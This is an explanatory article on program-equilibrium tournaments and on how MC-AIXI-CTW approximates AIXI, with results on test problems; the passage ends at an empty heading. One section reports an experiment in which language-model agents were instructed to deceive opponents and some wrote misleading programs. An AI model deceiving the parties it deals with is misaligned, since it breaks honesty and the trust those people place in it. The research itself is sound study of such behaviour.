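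Luck played a large part in this result. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. One commenter repeated the tournament 100 times, and the winner dropped to third place. An entry that had tied for seventh came first, with an average of 37.1 points. It cooperated with CooperateBot but waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. Its author expected only one point from those opponents anyway, and hoped the ones that simulated it would time out and get nothing.

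The entry that came second in the repeated runs was meant to copy opponents that could simulate it properly. Its author had expected many similar programs and a lot of mutual cooperation, but it defected in every match of the original tournament.

Another entrant wrote a variant of PrudentBot that simulated its opponents. The program crashed whenever an opponent also ran a simulation, because the entrant had misunderstood how Scheme's command for running code would behave in the tournament. The tournament therefore mostly tested programming skill and guesses about the other entries, and it provides little evidence about how well PrudentBot's rule works.

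In a 2014 tournament with eleven entries, programs played matches of 100 rounds and could simulate each other before each move. The two programs that tied for first simulated their opponents to check whether they would punish defection, and generally cooperated if they would. Repeated rounds made retaliation possible, which probably helped cooperative programs.

Filan took part in a later contest on the prediction site Manifold, where entrants wrote very short JavaScript programs and bet on the winner. The organiser disqualified programs that ran too long. Many entries searched the opponent's code for text that on its own would mean cooperation. Such text is easy to fake, though Filan thought the search was better than nothing for programs that could do little computation. Each person could enter three programs, and Filan realised afterwards that two of them could have helped the third to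 win by cooperating only with it.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can write far more programs than a tournament's human entrants and can revise them after seeing an opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can predict what such programs do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a Python library and had models classify each by whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to get the correct answers.

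Names and comments in the code could reveal the answer, so the researchers also prepared a version without comments or class names and another with every name scrambled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
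| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The best models lost only a few points when all names were scrambled, so they must have followed much of the code's logic. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. The question was also narrow, because the test counts both CooperateBot and tit for tat as cooperative, although only tit for tat punishes defection.

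In the next experiment, two agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair of programs played for ten rounds, and the agents then saw each other's code and wrote new programs. They did this ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

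The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets one point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. All types of agent generally did best against cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Another language model classified the strategies, and by its classifications only the deceptive agents wrote misleading programs with any frequency.

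Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first of the ten stages and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. Such programs can cooperate without reading any code, because each match lasts ten rounds and they can respond to the opponent's earlier moves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the single-move game that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot were designed for, which has no earlier moves to respond to.

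The researchers then used the average scores to calculate which types of agent would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. The calculation covered only these three types, so it can't establish a program equilibrium, which requires that no other program would do better.

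These experiments show which programs a model tends to write and which instructions lead to success against the others. They don't test cooperation by proof, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list the lack of formal verification as a limitation of their work.

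## How does MC-AIXI turn AIXI into a program that runs?

Unlike the programs in the last section, which could read their opponents' source code, AIXI has to infer from experience what kind of program its environment is. MC-AIXI-CTW keeps the structure of AIXI's equation but replaces two parts, one because it is incomputable and the other because it takes far too long to compute. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) still teach these two substitutions as the way to approximate AIXI in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

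### AIXI's equation

In each cycle *t*, the agent chooses an action a<sub>t</sub> and the environment returns a percept x<sub>t</sub>, made up of an observation o<sub>t</sub> and a reward r<sub>t</sub>. All the actions and percepts so far make up the history. AIXI chooses its next action as follows:

```
best a_t = argmax   Σ     max      Σ     ...   max      Σ     (r_t + ... + r_{t+m}) · ξ
            a_t    x_t  a_{t+1} x_{t+1}      a_{t+m} x_{t+m}

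ξ = Σ 2^(-length of q), over all programs q that output
    x_1 ... x_{t+m} when given a_1 ... a_{t+m}
```

The symbol ξ stands for the weight of one course of events, which is the actual history plus one possible future. Each program *q* is a candidate environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. It counts toward ξ only if it would output exactly the percepts in that course of events. Its weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so every additional bit halves the weight, and a program 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much.

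AIXI needs no separate learning procedure, because each percept removes from the sum every program that would have output something else, and the remaining programs make the predictions. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a proof that this works well for any computable environment, including random ones. If the shortest description of the environment has *K* bits, the expected sum of AIXI's squared prediction errors over all cycles is at most *K* ln 2. For a 1,000-bit description, the expected sum is at most about 693, however long the agent runs.

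The rest of the equation alternates between "max", where the agent chooses an action, and Σ, which averages over the percepts that might follow. This order lets later actions depend on earlier percepts. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to two programs, one that puts a prize behind the left door and one that puts it behind the right. Opening the correct door earns 10, opening the wrong one earns 0, and opening either door ends the game. The agent can also look first, which reduces its reward by 1. Opening a door at once earns 5 on average, while looking first earns 9 because the agent can then open the correct door. AIXI therefore looks first, without needing a separate rule for exploration.

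This only works if the agent plans at least two cycles ahead. With a horizon of one cycle, looking reduces the reward by 1 and gains nothing, so the agent guesses. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI's definition. Making it infinite doesn't solve the problem. In one of his examples, an agent that works for √*l* days in a row can then take *l* days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days should work for 10 days and rest for 100. An agent with an infinite horizon can always do better by working a little longer first, so it never takes a holiday and its total reward is zero.

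### What is incomputable and what only costs too much

The incomputable part is ξ. A computer could run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a total once that program had output the right percepts. The total would rise towards ξ, but nobody could tell how much was still missing, because some programs take a very long time to output the next percept and others never do. Functions that a program can approximate from below in this way are called lower semicomputable.

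Prediction is harder because the probability of the next percept is one such total divided by another, and as both rise, their ratio can move in either direction. Leike and Hutter state the result for Solomonoff's prior, the counterpart of ξ for an observer who only predicts. A program can approximate the prior's predictions in the limit, but in general it cannot approach them steadily from below or from above.

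By contrast, a program can plan by going through every possible future if the environment is known and computable, and there are finitely many actions, percepts and cycles. In this case, Leike and Hutter classify an agent that comes within a chosen margin of the best expected reward as computable. But the number of futures grows exponentially with the horizon, because each cycle multiplies it by the number of actions times the number of percepts.

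One test environment for MC-AIXI-CTW is a 4 × 4 grid, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right corner and is then moved to a random cell. The observations are uninformative, so the 2 possible percepts differ only in their reward. With 4 actions and a horizon of 12, there are 8<sup>12</sup> futures, or about 69 billion. A version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze has 4 actions and 2<sup>16</sup> possible observations. Even if the program ignores rewards and plans only 4 cycles ahead, there are 2<sup>72</sup> futures, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 150,000 years for one move.

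Hutter had already designed a computable relative of AIXI, AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits and lets each run for at most *t* steps per cycle. It uses only programs proven not to overestimate the reward they will earn, and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. Each cycle takes on the order of *t* · 2<sup>l</sup> steps. Even with *l* = 100, which is hardly enough for an interesting program, 2<sup>l</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

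### From all programs to all context trees

Veness and colleagues replace the set of all programs with a set of much simpler models called prediction suffix trees. They write the history as a string of bits, and each model predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, called the context. The tree determines how many recent bits the model uses. In one of their examples, if the last bit was 1, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.1. If the last bit was 0, the probability also depends on the bit before it, and is 0.3 if that bit was 1 and 0.5 if it was 0.

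The tree's shape says which contexts to distinguish, and counting supplies the probabilities. If a context has so far been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator gives

P(next bit is 1) = (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1)

The estimator starts at ½ and acts as if it had already seen half a zero and half a one. After a single zero it expects another zero with probability ¾. Multiplying its predictions together gives the probability of a whole string, which depends only on how many zeros and ones the string contains:

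KT(*a*, *b*) = [½ · 3⁄2 · … · (*a* − ½)] × [½ · 3⁄2 · … · (*b* − ½)] / (*a* + *b*)!

Nobody knows in advance which tree is right, so the program mixes all trees up to a fixed depth *D*, as AIXI mixes all programs. There are 677 trees of depth at most 4 and 458,330 of depth at most 5, and each further level roughly squares the number. The test environments use depths of up to 96, so the program can't go through the trees one by one.

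Context tree weighting, a method from data compression that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the exact mixture without listing the trees. It stores one large tree with a node for every context that has occurred. Each node *n* holds the counts *a* and *b* for its context and a weighted probability P<sub>w</sub>:

- At depth *D*, P<sub>w</sub>(*n*) = KT(*a*, *b*).
- At any other node, P<sub>w</sub>(*n*) = ½ KT(*a*, *b*) + ½ P<sub>w</sub>(*n*0) · P<sub>w</sub>(*n*1), where *n*0 and *n*1 are the contexts that extend *n* by one more bit into the past.

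In the second formula, one half covers models that stop at this node and use a single probability for the whole context, and the other covers those that split it in two. Each combination of stopping and splitting is one tree, so multiplying out the formula from the root produces one term for each possible tree. The value at the root is therefore the probability of the data under the mixture of all the trees.

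A tree's weight in this mixture is 2<sup>−Γ</sup>, where Γ is its number of nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. The three-leaf tree in the example above has five nodes, so its weight is 1/32 if *D* is 3. If *D* is 2, two of its leaves are at the maximum depth and its weight is 1/8. As in AIXI, simpler models start with more weight, but here a simpler model is a smaller tree instead of a shorter program. The two measures of simplicity can differ sharply, since a short program can compute the binary digits of π but no small tree predicts them.

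### An example with eight bits

Take the bits 01010101, preceded by a 1 that serves only as the first context, and let *D* be 1. There are two models. The unsplit model ignores the context and sees four zeros and four ones:

KT(4, 4) = (½ · 3⁄2 · 5⁄2 · 7⁄2)² / 8! ≈ 0.00107

The split model keeps separate counts for what follows a 1 and what follows a 0. Every 1 was followed by a 0, and every 0 by a 1, so it has one context with four zeros and another with four ones:

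KT(4, 0) · KT(0, 4) = (½ · 3⁄2 · 5⁄2 · 7⁄2 / 4!)² ≈ 0.2734² ≈ 0.0748

The value at the root is half of the first plus half of the second, or about 0.0379. The split model contributes 98.6% of that value, which is its weight after the eight bits. The table shows how the weight changes as the bits arrive.

| Bits seen | Unsplit model | Split model | Mixture | Weight on the split | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
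|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 66.7% | 0.667 |
| 0101 | 0.0234 | 0.1406 | 0.0820 | 85.7% | 0.786 |
| 010101 | 0.0049 | 0.0977 | 0.0513 | 95.2% | 0.857 |
| 01010101 | 0.00107 | 0.0748 | 0.0379 | 98.6% | 0.894 |

After eight bits, the split model gives a 0 the probability 4.5/5 = 0.9, and the unsplit model gives it 0.5. The mixture's prediction of 0.894 is the average of the two under the current weights. The program calculates it by adding a 0 to the counts, recalculating the root's value and dividing that by the old value.

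Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to depth *D*, because only those contexts match the recent bits. At a depth of 96, the program updates 97 nodes per bit, although the number of trees in the mixture has more than 10<sup>28</sup> digits. The result is the exact Bayesian mixture over the chosen trees, so this step introduces no further approximation.

### Adding actions and larger observations

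An agent's history includes its own actions, which ξ treats as given. Veness and colleagues' program does the same. It adds the bits of each action to the history, where they can serve as context for later bits, but it doesn't update any counts for them. It therefore learns what follows from an action without learning to predict which action the agent will take.

The first version, from Veness, Ng and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, uses a single tree for all the bits of a percept, which mixes up bits with different meanings. In the grid, each percept has one observation bit and one reward bit. After a long run of zeros, the context may not show which of them comes next, in which case the same counter records both.

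One remedy would be to treat the whole percept as a single symbol, but the 24-bit Pac-Man percept would then require an alphabet of more than 16 million symbols. A model that handles these symbols as unrelated cannot use the fact that two percepts differ only in whether a ghost is visible to the north.

The factored version, FAC-CTW, gives each bit position in the percept its own tree. The tree for the first bit uses the last *D* bits, the tree for the second uses the last *D* + 1, and so on, so each tree covers the same stretch of earlier history plus the bits of the current percept that come before its own. The probability of the percept is the product of the trees' predictions. Pac-Man requires 24 trees and tic-tac-toe 21. Veness and colleagues found that this version performed no worse than the single tree, and slightly better in some environments.

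### From every future to a sample of futures

The context trees make each future's probability quick to calculate, but there are still far too many futures to evaluate them all. The second substitution is therefore ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Go programs had already used Monte Carlo tree search successfully. ρUCT samples futures, mostly those that follow promising actions. The ρ stands for the model of the environment, which here is the mixture of context trees.

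The search builds a tree of possible continuations of the history, separate from the context trees. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the actual history, go down the search tree. Choose the agent's actions by the selection rule below, and draw each percept at random from the mixture, one bit at a time.
2. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
3. Continue to the horizon with actions chosen uniformly at random, again drawing the percepts from the mixture.
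4. Go back up the path. At each node, add one to the visit count and include the reward earned from there on in the node's average.

At a history *h*, the selection rule first tries every action once. After that it takes the action *a* with the highest value of

V(*ha*) / (*m*(β − α)) + C √(log T(*h*) / T(*ha*))

V(*ha*) is the average total reward in the simulations that took action *a* at this point, *m* is the number of cycles left before the horizon, and α and β are the smallest and largest possible rewards. Dividing by *m*(β − α) puts all values on the same scale. T(*h*) is the number of visits to the history, and T(*ha*) is the number of those visits that took action *a*. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its weight.

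Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, 10 cycles remain, and 100 simulations have passed through a node. Eighty went left and earned 6 on average, and 20 went right and averaged 5. With C = 1, going left scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and going right scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next simulation goes right. With C = 0.2, the scores are 0.65 and 0.60, so it goes left. Raising C makes the search tree broader and shallower.

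AIXI's equation takes a maximum at each of the agent's choices, whereas ρUCT stores an average. The average includes simulations that took bad actions, so at first it tends to be too low. As ρUCT chooses the better action in a growing share of simulations, the average approaches the maximum. Veness and colleagues rely on a 2006 result by Kocsis and Szepesvári that, with a suitable C, the estimates converge to the exact values as the number of simulations grows. We can infer little from it about how accurate the estimates are after 500 simulations, the number the program used per decision while learning.

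Each simulated percept also updates the context trees, so later percepts in the same simulation depend on earlier ones, as they would in real experience. This preserves AIXI's reason for looking behind the door, because the simulated agent knows more after it has looked. But simulated percepts are not evidence about the real environment, so the program has to restore the context trees after every simulation. Copying the trees each time would take too long, so the program goes through the simulated bits in reverse order and subtracts each one from the counts.

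### One cycle and its cost

In the 4 × 4 grid, the program uses context trees of depth 96, a horizon of 12 and 500 simulations. One cycle goes as follows:

1. **Predict and search.** Run 500 simulations from the current history. Each imagines 12 actions and 12 percepts of 2 bits each, then undoes its changes to the context trees.
2. **Act.** Take the action with the highest average reward, or occasionally a random one. Add its 2 bits to the history.
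3. **Update.** Receive the actual observation and reward, add each bit to the counts in its own context tree, and recalculate the weighted probabilities on the affected paths.
4. **Continue.** Keep the part of the search tree that matches what happened, or discard the whole tree, and start the next cycle.

Almost all the computation goes into planning. Each simulation updates about 97 nodes for each of 24 bits, or roughly 2,300 updates, and needs as many again to undo them. The 500 simulations take about 2.3 million updates, while learning from the real percept takes about 200. Veness and colleagues report 0.3 seconds per cycle for this environment on a workstation of the time. Across their smaller environments, the search took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds per cycle, and the slowest used 25,000 simulations.

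The time per cycle doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running, because each path has the same length however much data the counts contain. Memory use does grow, because each percept bit can add up to about *D* nodes. Over 25,000 cycles in the grid, that comes to at most about 4.8 million nodes. A complete context tree of depth 96 would have more than 10<sup>28</sup>, but the program creates nodes only for contexts that have occurred.

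Speed also depends heavily on how the code is written. In *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, Noah (2026) reports that a new Rust implementation ran 70 to 140 times as fast as an older Python version and 1.4 to 3 times as fast as an older C++ one. In 18 trials, the Rust program earned the least reward of the three in 6, the most in 5, and the middle amount in 7. Chance differences between correct programs would produce roughly this pattern, though such a comparison could easily miss a small bug.

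*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces *AIQI*, an agent that avoids most of the computation MC-AIXI needs for planning. AIQI mixes predictions of how much reward will follow each action, rather than models of the environment, so it doesn't have to simulate futures percept by percept. In Noah's implementation, the version with context trees generally runs 5 to 10 times as fast as MC-AIXI-CTW.

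### What the programmer has to decide

AIXI's definition leaves open the horizon and, according to Hutter, some less important details, such as the reference machine that runs the programs and the sets of possible actions and percepts. MC-AIXI-CTW requires many more decisions, which Veness and colleagues made separately for each environment. The table shows their settings for learning in five of these environments. In Tiger, the agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen first. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards.

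| Environment | Bits per cycle (action + observation + reward) | Depth *D* in bits | Cycles that *D* covers | Horizon | Random actions at the start | Cycles until this rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 96 | 24 | 12 | 90% | 6,900 |
| Tiger | 2 + 2 + 7 = 11 | 96 | 8.7 | 5 | 99% | 6,900 |
| Kuhn poker | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | 42 | 5.3 | 2 | 99% | 6,900 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4 + 18 + 3 = 25 | 64 | 2.6 | 9 | 99.99% | 693,000 |
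| Pac-Man | 2 + 16 + 8 = 26 | 96 | 3.7 | 4 | 99.99% | 69,000 |

How percepts are encoded affects how much the agent can remember, because the depth is measured in bits. Tiger has only three rewards: −100 for meeting the tiger, −1 for listening and 10 for finding the gold. The program shifts them so that none is negative and writes them as ordinary binary numbers, which takes 7 bits. Numbering the three rewards would take only 2 bits, and a depth of 96 would then cover 16 cycles instead of fewer than 9. But the programmer would have to know the possible rewards in advance and tell the agent what each number stands for.

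A longer code is sometimes better than a shorter one. A tic-tac-toe board has 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 arrangements of crosses, noughts and empty squares, so 15 bits would be enough to number them. The experiments use 18 bits, two for each square, so that a context tree can respond to a single square. If the arrangements were simply numbered, changing one square could change many bits.

The order of the bits matters too, because a context tree splits on the most recent bit first. To use a bit from 20 places back, it has to split on the 19 bits in between. If those vary freely, the information is spread over as many as 2<sup>19</sup> pairs of contexts, and the agent has to learn each pair separately from experience. Veness and colleagues suggest letting the trees split on other yes-or-no questions about the history. This would keep the calculation efficient, but the programmer would have to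 choose the questions.

Setting *D* too high does less harm than setting it too low. The tree that ignores all context has a weight of one half whatever the maximum depth, and other small trees keep most of their weight as *D* grows. The main drawback of a higher *D* is more computation, which grows in proportion to *D*. If *D* is too low, the agent cannot learn a pattern that depends on bits further back than *D*, however much experience it has.

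A longer horizon lets the agent plan for later rewards, but each simulation takes longer, and the same number of simulations covers a smaller share of the possible futures. The programmer therefore has to choose the horizon and the number of simulations together. The programmer also has to choose the constant C and how the simulated agent acts once it leaves the search tree. How it acts there can matter a great deal with a few hundred simulations, but would make no difference with unlimited simulations, because the search tree would eventually reach the horizon everywhere.

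Finally, the programmer has to decide how much the agent should explore. AIXI gathers information when doing so increases its expected reward within its horizon, which in theory can be its whole remaining life. MC-AIXI-CTW plans only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so like the agent that guesses a door, it assigns no value to information that would only help later. Veness and colleagues therefore make it take random actions at a rate that falls over time. In Pac-Man, almost every action is random at first, and about half still are after 69,000 cycles. To measure what the agent has learned, they switch off the random actions for 5,000 cycles. The example logs in *MC-AIXI-CTW*, a simpler implementation by Hutter and Visentin, follow a similar plan, with 5,000 cycles of exploration and then 5,000 of evaluation.

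## How well have AIXI approximations performed, and on what?

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW on nine problems in 2011. It scored close to the optimum on the eight smaller ones. On the ninth, a version of Pac-Man, it played reasonably but with obvious gaps. Later approximations have handled more structured environments, but these are still small compared with those other learning agents can handle.

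### The test problems of 2011

Most of the problems are standard ones in which the agent's latest observation doesn't tell it everything it needs to know. A good strategy is easy to compute from the rules, but the agent started without them, so it had to learn how each environment worked while looking for a good strategy.

- **1D maze:** four cells in a row, with a reward of 1 for reaching the third. Every observation is the same.
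- **Cheese maze:** a mouse senses only the walls around its cell, so different cells can look alike. The cheese is worth 10, each step costs 1, and bumping into a wall costs 10.
- **Tiger:** listening indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.
- **Extended Tiger:** the agent starts in a chair. It can hear the tiger only while sitting, but has to stand up before it can open a door. The gold is worth 30 instead of 10.
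- **4 × 4 grid:** the agent looks for the bottom right corner without seeing where it is.
- **Tic-tac-toe:** the opponent moves at random. A win earns 2, a draw 1, a loss −2 and an illegal move −3.
- **Biased rock-paper-scissors:** an opponent that has just won with rock plays rock again, and otherwise it plays at random.
- **Kuhn poker:** the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, which limits the agent's average profit to 1/18 of a chip per round.

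The table shows the resources Veness and colleagues report for near-optimal play, and the average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles without random exploration. The last column gives the best possible average in the five cases where it is easy to calculate from the rules.

| Environment | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
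| 1D maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

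In rock-paper-scissors, the agent should play scissors whenever the opponent is playing at random. It loses to rock one time in three, and can then win the next round with paper. A quarter of all rounds are therefore certain wins, and the rest break even on average. In the grid, an agent that can't see its position does best by alternating between right and down, reaching the corner in about 4.1 moves on average. In Tiger, the agent scored slightly above the best long-run average, which can easily happen by chance in 5,000 cycles.

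Kuhn poker uses only three cards but required by far the most experience, probably because the possible profit is tiny compared with the swings in winnings caused by the luck of the deal. The two Tiger problems required the most planning.

### What the comparisons in 2011 measured

Veness and colleagues also ran two other programs that learn from histories. U-Tree, from 1996, groups histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test shows that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ, from 2010, predicts with a method based on Lempel–Ziv data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in every environment where they ran. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't play tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it goes through every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well in most environments, but its tests for splitting states took so long that some runs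 had to stop early.

The comparison favours MC-AIXI-CTW in one respect, because it shows how much reward each program earned after a given amount of experience, and MC-AIXI-CTW generally used more computation per decision. Its rivals store an estimate of each action's value, so they don't have to search. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned it for each environment.

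Veness and colleagues tested how much the search tree contributed by replacing ρUCT with a simpler planner, which tries each possible first action many times, continues at random, and picks the action with the highest average reward. With the same number of simulations, this planner did about as well in six of the eight environments. In the other two, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors and from 3.97 to −0.97 in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen, stand and open a door in the right order. They concluded that in many of their problems, an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. Most of the scores are therefore better evidence for the context trees than for the tree search.

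### Pac-Man and the limits of the agent

The Pac-Man game has a 17 × 17 maze and about 10<sup>60</sup> possible situations. The agent observes only 16 bits, which cover adjacent walls, ghosts and food in direct line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill is active. It gets 10 points for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point for each move, 10 for running into a wall and 50 when a ghost catches it.

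The agent's average reward rose over 250,000 cycles of experience and with more simulations per decision, up to 5,000. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the results don't show how far the agent fell short of it. Veness and colleagues watched it play and saw it avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. But it hadn't learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

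"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" attributes the main limitations of its agent to two approximations. The agent does badly if no context tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and it needs a prohibitive amount of experience if only a large tree does. The paper calls it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. The agent also depends on random actions to explore. This was enough for the test problems, but the paper expected harder ones to need a better method.

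In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned to predict which actions its own search would choose, and used these predictions instead of random actions to complete its simulations. This significantly raised its score in the cheese maze, and the other environments tested showed similar behaviour.

### Overtaken on its own test problems

*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) reports that the small problems were no longer useful for telling good algorithms apart. The paper reviews a related approach that compresses the agent's history into a small set of states and then applies standard reinforcement learning to those states. A 2011 program of this kind was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW on the small problems. Another, from 2012, solved mazes that require a long memory, which ordinary context trees could not handle. A third, from 2013, estimates the value of actions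 directly, without building a model of the environment, and outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW on partially observable Pac-Man.

Daswani and colleagues wanted to move on to Atari 2600 games, which the Arcade Learning Environment had recently made available as a test for learning programs. A tree search with access to the game's simulator can play these games well, so they planned to train a program to imitate such a search. By 2014 they had only preliminary results and gave no game scores. Their program accurately predicted the search's value estimates on its training data, but they warned that this didn't guarantee good play.

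### Universal agents in mazes

Theorists had proposed several variants of AIXI, mostly to improve its exploration. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran the first experiments on these variants. *AIXIjs* (2017) presents their JavaScript programs as a demonstration that anyone can run in a web browser.

The agents move through a 10 × 10 maze and sense only whether the four adjacent tiles are walls. One tile contains a dispenser that looks like empty floor. An agent standing on it has a 75% chance of getting 100 points each cycle. An agent loses 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. The best strategy is to find the dispenser and stay there. Each agent planned 6 cycles ahead with 600 simulations per decision, and the scores are averages over 50 runs.

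A mixture of all possible mazes would be too large, since even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion arrangements, so Aslanides and colleagues used two smaller models. In the first, the agent knows everything about the maze except where the dispenser is, which leaves 100 hypotheses. In the second, it has separate beliefs about each tile and also has to learn the layout.

An agent using AIXI's decision rule did much better with the second model. It knew less at the start, so it had more to learn and explored for longer. With either model, however, it had effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. In one larger maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

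Thompson sampling has a better theoretical guarantee than AIXI's rule, because it makes the agent asymptotically optimal. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives this as one way to repair AIXI's exploration. But Thompson sampling usually did worse than AIXI's rule in the mazes. The agent would walk to one tile and wait there to see whether it dispensed a reward. If the chosen hypothesis placed the dispenser more than 6 steps away, the reward lay beyond the planning horizon. Planning with a single hypothesis takes less computation, so the gap narrowed when both agents had a horizon of 10 and a tenth of a second per decision.

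Other agents ignore the dispenser's reward and seek knowledge instead. Two of them value percepts they considered unlikely. With the first model, these two stay at the dispenser once they find it, because they can never predict its next payout. A third agent values changes in its own beliefs, so it stops valuing random payouts once it has nothing to learn from them. It explored more of the maze than the other two, and in one run it had discovered over 90% of it by cycle 440.

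In the experiments, an agent that always acts on the simplest hypothesis not yet refuted did much better than an agent using AIXI's rule when the dispenser always gave a reward, but this result depended heavily on the set-up. The "simplest" hypothesis was the one closest to the front of a list that began in the agent's starting corner, so this agent searched nearby tiles first. The agent using AIXI's rule gave all tiles equal weight and often went deep into the maze before it had checked the tiles close by.

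Surprisingly, an agent using AIXI's rule collected less reward when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it did so 75% of the time. With a reliable dispenser, a single visit without a reward rules out a tile. The agent soon eliminates most nearby tiles, leaving few possible dispenser locations within the 6 steps it plans ahead.

All these agents had most of their environment built into their models, so the experiments compare ways of exploring more than they test universal learning. Aslanides and colleagues describe the algorithms as models of rational behaviour and don't intend them as practical learning programs.

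### Adding human knowledge

The context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW split only on the most recent bits. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) lets the trees split on any yes-or-no statement about the history that a programmer can write in a formal logic. A selection step keeps the statements that help predict rewards. The resulting agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, mixes all the trees it can build from these statements, and it plans with ρUCT.

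On four small problems, the agent did at least as well as U-Tree and another program that builds decision trees. The main test was a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people whose contacts were taken from a real email network. In each step, the agent received incomplete and unreliable test results and chose one of 11 actions. It could do nothing, quarantine a share of the best-connected people for one step, or vaccinate some of them. It lost 1 point for each person quarantined, 0.5 for each person vaccinated, and further points for every positive test. Ending the epidemic earned it 2 points per person.

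The agent started with 1,489 candidate statements, such as whether the observed infection rate in some group was within a certain range. It learned sensible strategies that depended on the vaccine's strength. With a weak vaccine, it used quarantine almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. With a strong one, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine only at certain moments. The two decision-tree programs received the same statements but didn't improve with experience.

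With the strong vaccine, the agent kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although a third dose had no effect. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that none of the 1,489 statements contained the information needed to learn this. When they selected statements using random forests, a common method, instead of their own method, the agent's rewards didn't improve. Their results show that the approach can work on a fairly complex problem if the programmer supplies suitable statements, but they didn't compare it with neural networks.

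A follow-up, *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023), introduced DynamicHedgeAIXI, which lets a human operator add new models of the environment while the agent is running and can drop old ones to save resources. Each model estimates how much reward every action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted average estimate. The weights depend on how well each model has predicted past rewards. A new model has no record, so it starts with the weight it would have if it had predicted as well as the agent so far. It can then gain influence quickly if it predicts well, but it doesn't dominate at once. In tests that again included epidemic control, the agent adapted quickly to new models that improved its performance.

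### Neural networks trained on random programs

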